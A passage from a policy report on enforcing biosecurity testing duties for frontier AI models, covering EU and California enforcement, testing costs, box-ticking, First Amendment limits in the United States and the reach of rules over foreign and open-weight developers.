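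The European Commission issued information requests in August 2026, the same month it gained the power to fine these companies. A request is not a finding that anyone broke the law. No authority appears to have penalised a developer yet for a missing or inaccurate biosecurity test record.

Such cases may not be easy to follow in California. From 1 January 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish annual reports on critical safety incidents, according to ZwillGen, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated.

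### Cost and box-ticking

Developers of frontier models can afford a testing duty. At the chip prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million to $210 million, so a $2 million programme of tests would increase that cost by 1–1.4%. For a specialised model the size of Evo 2, the same tests would increase the cost by roughly 50%. A government that wanted specialised models tested could pay for the tests or run them itself.

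Box-ticking is a more serious problem. Once a law names a test, companies may run that test and nothing else, even after it is no longer adequate for newer models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar approach in California, where companies design their own risk management and the government verifies their claims.

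Transparency alone doesn't solve the incentive problem, though, because a company can be completely open about a weak test. The law could define what a test must be able to detect and let an agency revise the list of acceptable tests every year. Reviewers could also add a few unannounced questions.

This would give officials more power, which some critics already oppose. Before the 2026 amendment, Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to how much authority the Act gave state executive agencies. Public consultation and an expiry date for each version of the list would limit that power but would also slow the agency down.

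### Constitutional limits in the United States

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not require online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children. The court found that the First Amendment applied even though the reports were confidential. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court ruled against a requirement that social media companies report on how they handled categories such as hate speech.

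Courts are usually more lenient when the government requires a business to disclose plain facts about its product. Test questions, answers, settings and scores are closer to plain facts than an opinion about the chance of a catastrophe is. A duty to keep and disclose existing test files is therefore probably easier to defend than a duty to write a new assessment of the danger. A minimum testing duty mainly regulates what a company does, although the company could still object to reporting its conclusions.

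In December 2025 xAI brought a related challenge, suing California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

An AI law that lets officials demand test files should give developers a short period to object and require them to preserve the files in the meantime. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police demand hotel guest records on the spot, because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before being punished for refusing. The hotels did not challenge their duty to keep the records.

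### Developers abroad and open weights

A foreign company that sells its model to American or European customers has something to lose if it ignores the law. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", and New York's Act covers models deployed or operating even partly in the state. New York's Act counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment, so it could apply to a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

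A fine would be much harder to collect from a developer with no staff, customers or assets in the country. Regulators could instead put duties on domestic companies that host the developer's model or sell services based on it, such as obtaining the test record or running the minimum tests themselves. Those duties would not stop someone from running a downloaded copy at home.

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, which makes part of the work easier. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Officials could use a similar biosecurity test to learn what an open model can do, but only after its release, and they could not learn from it what the developer had known beforehand.

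Domestic developers argue that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. This argument has some force for long pre-release reviews, which can delay a product, but much less for record retention, which costs little and delays nothing. Foreign governments could reduce the advantage of moving abroad by adopting the same testing and record rules, but a developer in a country that refused would remain largely beyond the reach of enforcement.
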